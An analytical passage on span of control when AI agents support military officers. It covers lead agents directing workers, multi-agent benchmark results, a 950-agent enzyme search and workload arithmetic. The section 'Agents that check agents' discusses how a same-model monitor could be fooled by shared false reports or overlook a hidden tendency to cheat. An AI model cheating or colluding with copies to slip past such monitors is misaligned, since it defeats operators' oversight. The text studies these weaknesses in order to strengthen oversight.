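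One compromise is to let the software act alone only where a mistake is unlikely or a delay is certain to be fatal. Patriot could fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which move very differently from aircraft, and wait for approval before firing at anything that might have a pilot. This rule alone would have saved neither aircraft in 2003, because a crew decided to fire at the Tornado and the software reported a ballistic missile in the F/A-18's case. A protected corridor for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board also recommended, might have helped either aircraft if it had been inside.

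Control can also move back and forth as conditions change. Yan and colleagues simulated a supervisor who considered recent errors when choosing whether to direct a project personally or leave it to an agent. This did better overall than always directing the project or always leaving it to the agent, once they had accounted for the human's time and each handover. But their simulated supervisor learns of every error immediately. A real one might find out several minutes later, after the errors had multiplied, and would then need time to understand the situation before taking over.

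A supervisor who sets limits still faces deadlines, because the limits go out of date. An area that held only enemy vehicles at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock. If revising and checking the limits for one group of agents takes 20 minutes, and new limits are needed every two hours, one person can keep six groups up to date. If they are needed every 40 minutes, that person can manage only two groups, however many agents are in each.

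## AI agents as intermediate supervisors

An officer who can direct only seven agents could have each of them direct seven more. That gives 49 agents in the lowest layer, and adding another layer gives 343, while the officer still directs only seven. If operators can copy agents, they can also copy supervisors, so one person's attention might no longer limit the size of the force.

The U.S. Army deals with wide spans in the same way, by grouping units under another echelon. This is how a general with six direct subordinates can lead 15,000 soldiers. But an extra echelon slows orders and needs leaders who take years to train. An operator can start a lead agent (an agent that directs other agents) in seconds, so an army that tolerates three echelons of people might accept six echelons of agents if lead agents can do what junior leaders do.

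### What a lead agent does

A lead agent divides a task among worker agents, briefs them, checks their results and reports a summary. Information can be lost at each step.

Some tasks are better left undivided. Suppose the intelligence officer wants to find missile launchers in a valley, and a lead agent gives each of 20 workers one square of the map. A convoy that crosses a boundary may look like two small groups of trucks, because no worker sees all of it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) had agents craft objects in Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A lead agent split the same job among three workers, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting worker had anything necessary to do.

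The briefing can leave out the reason for the task. The officer may want the launchers found because a relief column will pass at dawn, but a worker told only to look for launchers won't mention a mined road. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term "zone of indifference" to the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because each agent accepts its brief as given. People also accept orders this way, though a captain who knows the colonel may guess what the order left out.

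To check the results, the lead usually reads the workers' reports and not the hours of video behind them, because watching it all would mean redoing the work. Its own summary then leaves out more detail. A worker's "probably a launcher, but the image is blurred" may become "launcher in square 14", and then one of "three launchers" in the report to the officer. If each handover preserves 90% of the important details, two handovers preserve 81% and four preserve 66%.

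A good lead agent can also recover information by comparing reports. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors from omitting relevant facts fell to 8.3% under a lead agent, from a baseline of 16% to 25%. *OrchBench* (2026), which tests plans for agent teams in simulation, finds that success depends less on the number of agents than on preserving information between interdependent tasks. Adding workers is therefore a poor way to make up for bad briefs from the lead agent.

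### The lead agent's own span

A model's limited context restricts how many workers a lead agent can direct, much as limited attention restricts a person. *SSR* (2026) measured part of this burden by having a model choose the right agent for each of 250 requests from a list of descriptions. Lengthening the list from ten agents to 1,000 increased the text the model had to read from 771 tokens to 63,645 and the time for each choice from 0.7 seconds to 2.6. When a search program first cut the list to ten candidates, the model read about 767 tokens however many agents were available.

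For a lead agent, choosing a worker is easier than reading what the worker sends back. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) counts writing a directive, handing it to a specialist and digesting the specialist's long output as one step. It equates six of these steps with 20 to 30 ordinary reasoning steps. If 20 workers each return 2,000 tokens, their lead must read 40,000 tokens per round. With 1,000 workers, it would have to read two million. The operator can ask for shorter reports, which lose more detail, or add another layer of leads.

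Context differs from attention in ways that mostly favor agents. An operator can count exactly how much context a lead agent has used, and can switch to a model with more, start a fresh copy or divide the workers between two leads, none of which is possible with a tired colonel. But a person who forgets a report often remembers that there was one, while an agent may have no trace of text that the software has removed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of trimming context across four models and 176 settings. Trimming helped mainly by preventing failures when the context overflowed. Making the removed text recoverable didn't improve accuracy, and the models rarely retrieved it, so a lead agent given a complete archive may not consult it.

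### Experiments with single agents and groups

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralized groups, a lead agent divided the work and checked it over several rounds. In the other two kinds, agents exchanged findings directly, either with a lead agent or without one. All arrangements had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, and the main comparison used groups of up to four agents.

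| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

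The changes are relative, so +80.8% in finance means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis suited a group because one worker could study the news while others read company filings or looked at operations. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before, and the group used its budget on messages.

Averaged over all six tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, groups with a lead 46.3% and independent groups 37.0%. Adding a lead recovered most of the drop in success rate from splitting up the work, but groups with a lead still did no better than a single agent with the same budget. They also took almost four times as many turns (27.7 against 7.2), which matters to a commander waiting for an answer.

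Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while groups with a lead amplified them only 4.4 times. They estimated these figures from records of the agents' work, and the figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Groups failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. When the analysis controlled for other features of the groups, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success. The results support having a lead check the work, but the benefit is much smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

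They also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, since adding a lead agent also worsened results on the typed-command tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. If the estimate holds for newer models, lead agents will help less with tasks of this size, although people will probably give those models larger tasks that no single agent can finish.

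The best group size varied even between two Google models. In groups of up to nine, the weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one gained little from a lead agent in groups larger than five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested between one and 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents for most applications and at six for one. Tokens per agent are a weak basis for setting a span of control, even though eight looks close to the military limit. Each agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. Total use also rose with every added agent, and tokens don't measure whether the application worked.

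Wu and colleagues also built teams around a coordinator. Like Graicunas, they counted possible relationships. Thirty-two agents that can all talk to one another form 496 pairs, while a lead with 31 workers needs only 31 links. Their coordinated teams matched other multi-agent systems in quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer. A lead can reduce the number of conversations, but workers can still end up waiting for it.

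Much of the disagreement about whether groups of agents outperform single agents is due to differences in computing budget. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites a research system from Anthropic in which a lead agent and its workers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, using about 15 times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), cited in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), found that single agents did better than groups on questions with several linked steps when both had the same thinking budget. An organization with plenty of computing power can reasonably use a group that does better only by using more of it, but a headquarters running its agents on a few machines and a generator may not be able to.

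The VAT study includes a useful control for testing this: a lead agent with just one worker. Comparing that pair with an agent working alone isolates the overhead of having a lead from any benefit of parallel work.

On the web task, groups with strong workers under a weak lead did better than groups with weak workers under a strong lead, for all three companies' models. This goes against the military habit of promoting the most capable people. The result comes from a single benchmark, and finding a fact on the web needs less judgment from a leader than planning an attack. But an operator who can afford only a few copies of the best model shouldn't assume that they should all be leads.

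### The search with 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger deployment, in which about 950 copies of its model Claude searched DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the database held 1.9 billion protein clusters. Zhang (2026) reports in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that the search began with one prompt and ran for 21 hours. The agents narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme from a virus, checked them against known families and the literature, and submitted the finding for human review.

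The people at the end had to review only 20 candidates instead of 200,000. The agents could work in parallel because the judgment of one enzyme seldom affects the judgment of another, so the search is better evidence for a wide span of control than for a deep chain of command. If an agent wrongly rejected an interesting enzyme, nobody was likely to notice or suffer for it. The intelligence officer has to worry more about rejected items, since one of them may be the launcher.

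Sources disagree about how independently the agents worked. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the agents with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Yoon and colleagues add that transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist connected with the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist doubted the AI had made the discovery on its own, and that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which the company denies.

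The transcripts are good evidence about the moment when an agent noticed the repeats, but weaker evidence about supervision, which includes choosing the question, adjusting the setup after failed attempts and deciding which candidates deserve a second look. If people spent weeks on supervision, the ratio of 950 agents to a handful of scientists is misleading, and counting the hours those people spent would be more useful than counting agents.

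People also did the laboratory work. They confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, but the system's function is still unknown. *Media Monitor* reports biologists' complaint that finding an odd group of genes is often the easy part. If so, the agents expanded the search, which was the easiest part of the job to expand, and people still had to do the experiments.

### Agents that check agents

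Anthropic's programmers already rely on agents to review other agents' work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human reviewer would do. But the number of rounds is poor evidence of quality, because a reviewing agent spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

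Fifty reviews by the same model also provide much less evidence than fifty independent reviews. In Epoch AI's November tests, models preferred their own output to better human work, so a lead agent's approval is weaker evidence of quality when its workers are copies of it. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) warn in *The CASE Framework* that agents that look independent can fail together because they share a base model. An agent that monitors others built on the same model for bad behavior may be fooled by the same false reports that fool them, and if the model has a hidden tendency to cheat, the monitor could overlook their cheating.

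Suppose a group of workers makes 100 mistakes, and a checker catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to recognize. If the checker shares no blind spots with the workers, it misses ten. If 40 of the mistakes come from a blind spot they share, it misses those 40 and six of the other 60, for a total of 46. Adding a second copy of the checker could at best reduce that total to 40. Replacing the checker with a different model that shares the blind spot for only ten of those 40 mistakes would reduce it to 19.

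This supports the usual reply, which is to use different models and automatic tests. Checking work can be much easier than doing it, as with a sudoku. Tomašev and colleagues give formal checks of software and mathematical proofs as cases where a delegator needs little trust in whoever did the work. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that worked on shared code, without active human intervention, to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which is a demanding test that doesn't depend on an agent's opinion of its own work.

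The experiments by Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. Groups that checked their work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% in finance, where answers were structured numbers. But on the web task, groups with a lead and a mixture of models scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model. A different model is useful as a checker only if it is good enough at the task to recognize a mistake.

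Software can check some military tasks, such as whether a drone's route enters a forbidden area or whether a convoy has enough fuel. But it can't look up whether a blurred shape was a launcher, and the commander may act before anyone finds out. A test can also contain the same misunderstanding it is meant to detect. If a lead agent wrongly thinks the officer wants only launchers reported, and writes both the brief and the test, a report that omits the mined road will pass.

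### What still reaches the officer

Whether layers of agents reduce the officer's workload depends on which decisions the lead agents may make themselves. In the earlier time budget, the officer spent eight minutes an hour directing and checking each agent that worked at human speed. Assume that each lead agent takes the same time, and that once every ten hours each worker reaches a decision reserved for a person, which the officer makes in two minutes.

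| Arrangement | Workers | Minutes an hour on directing and checking | Minutes an hour on reserved decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer directs seven workers | 7 | 56 | 1.4 | 57 |
| Five leads with 20 workers each | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Five senior leads, each with five leads of 20 workers | 500 | 40 | 100 | 140 |

With one layer of lead agents, the officer can use 100 workers instead of seven for about the same effort. A second layer doesn't provide the same relief, because the number of decisions reserved for the officer grows with the number of workers, regardless of how many layers separate them. The officer could let the leads make most of these decisions, but that would mean giving up authority, which the same agents could have received without an extra layer.

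Conflicts between lead agents also go to whoever is at the top. For example, two lead agents may each plan a sensible convoy but route it down the same narrow road. Richard and colleagues note that results can be valid separately but conflict when combined. Blycha and colleagues ask how an organization should resolve conflicts between its agents and what chain of command applies among them. They think courts will be slow to answer the legal questions, if they answer them at all.

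The checking that leads take over is harder to judge, because their summaries may leave out mistakes the leads missed. Checking a random sample of tasks helps. If the officer's staff check 300 tasks and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about one time in 20. This holds whether the agents completed 10,000 tasks or a million. At a minute each, the 300 checks take five hours, which two assistants could manage in a shift. But an error rate just below 1% still means almost 10,000 mistakes in a million tasks, and a sample of 300 will probably miss a rare, fatal error.

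An alarm that skips the hierarchy can catch some of those. Telukunta and colleagues take this idea from the management theorist Stafford Beer, who wanted severe warnings to reach the responsible person unfiltered. A worker that sees a red cross on a roof could alert the officer directly, without waiting for two leads to summarize it. The alarms need a strict threshold, because if each of 500 workers raised one false alarm every 50 hours, the officer would get ten an hour.

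Layers also make it harder for the officer to step in. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate to other agents, the human operator understands the system less well. Programmers who don't know their code can stop and read it, but an officer whose lead agent has gone wrong may have to take over 20 workers immediately, knowing them only from summaries, much as a successor does when a commander is killed. Adding lead agents would not help against a missile that arrives in one minute unless they already had permission to act. The officer still needs sleep and is still responsible for what all 500 workers do.

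A headquarters can measure how much of the supervision its lead agents do by planting mistakes in the workers' reports. Staff then count how many the leads catch, how many the officer catches and how many both miss. If the officer's share rises after the headquarters adds workers, the leads have reached the limit of their own span of control.
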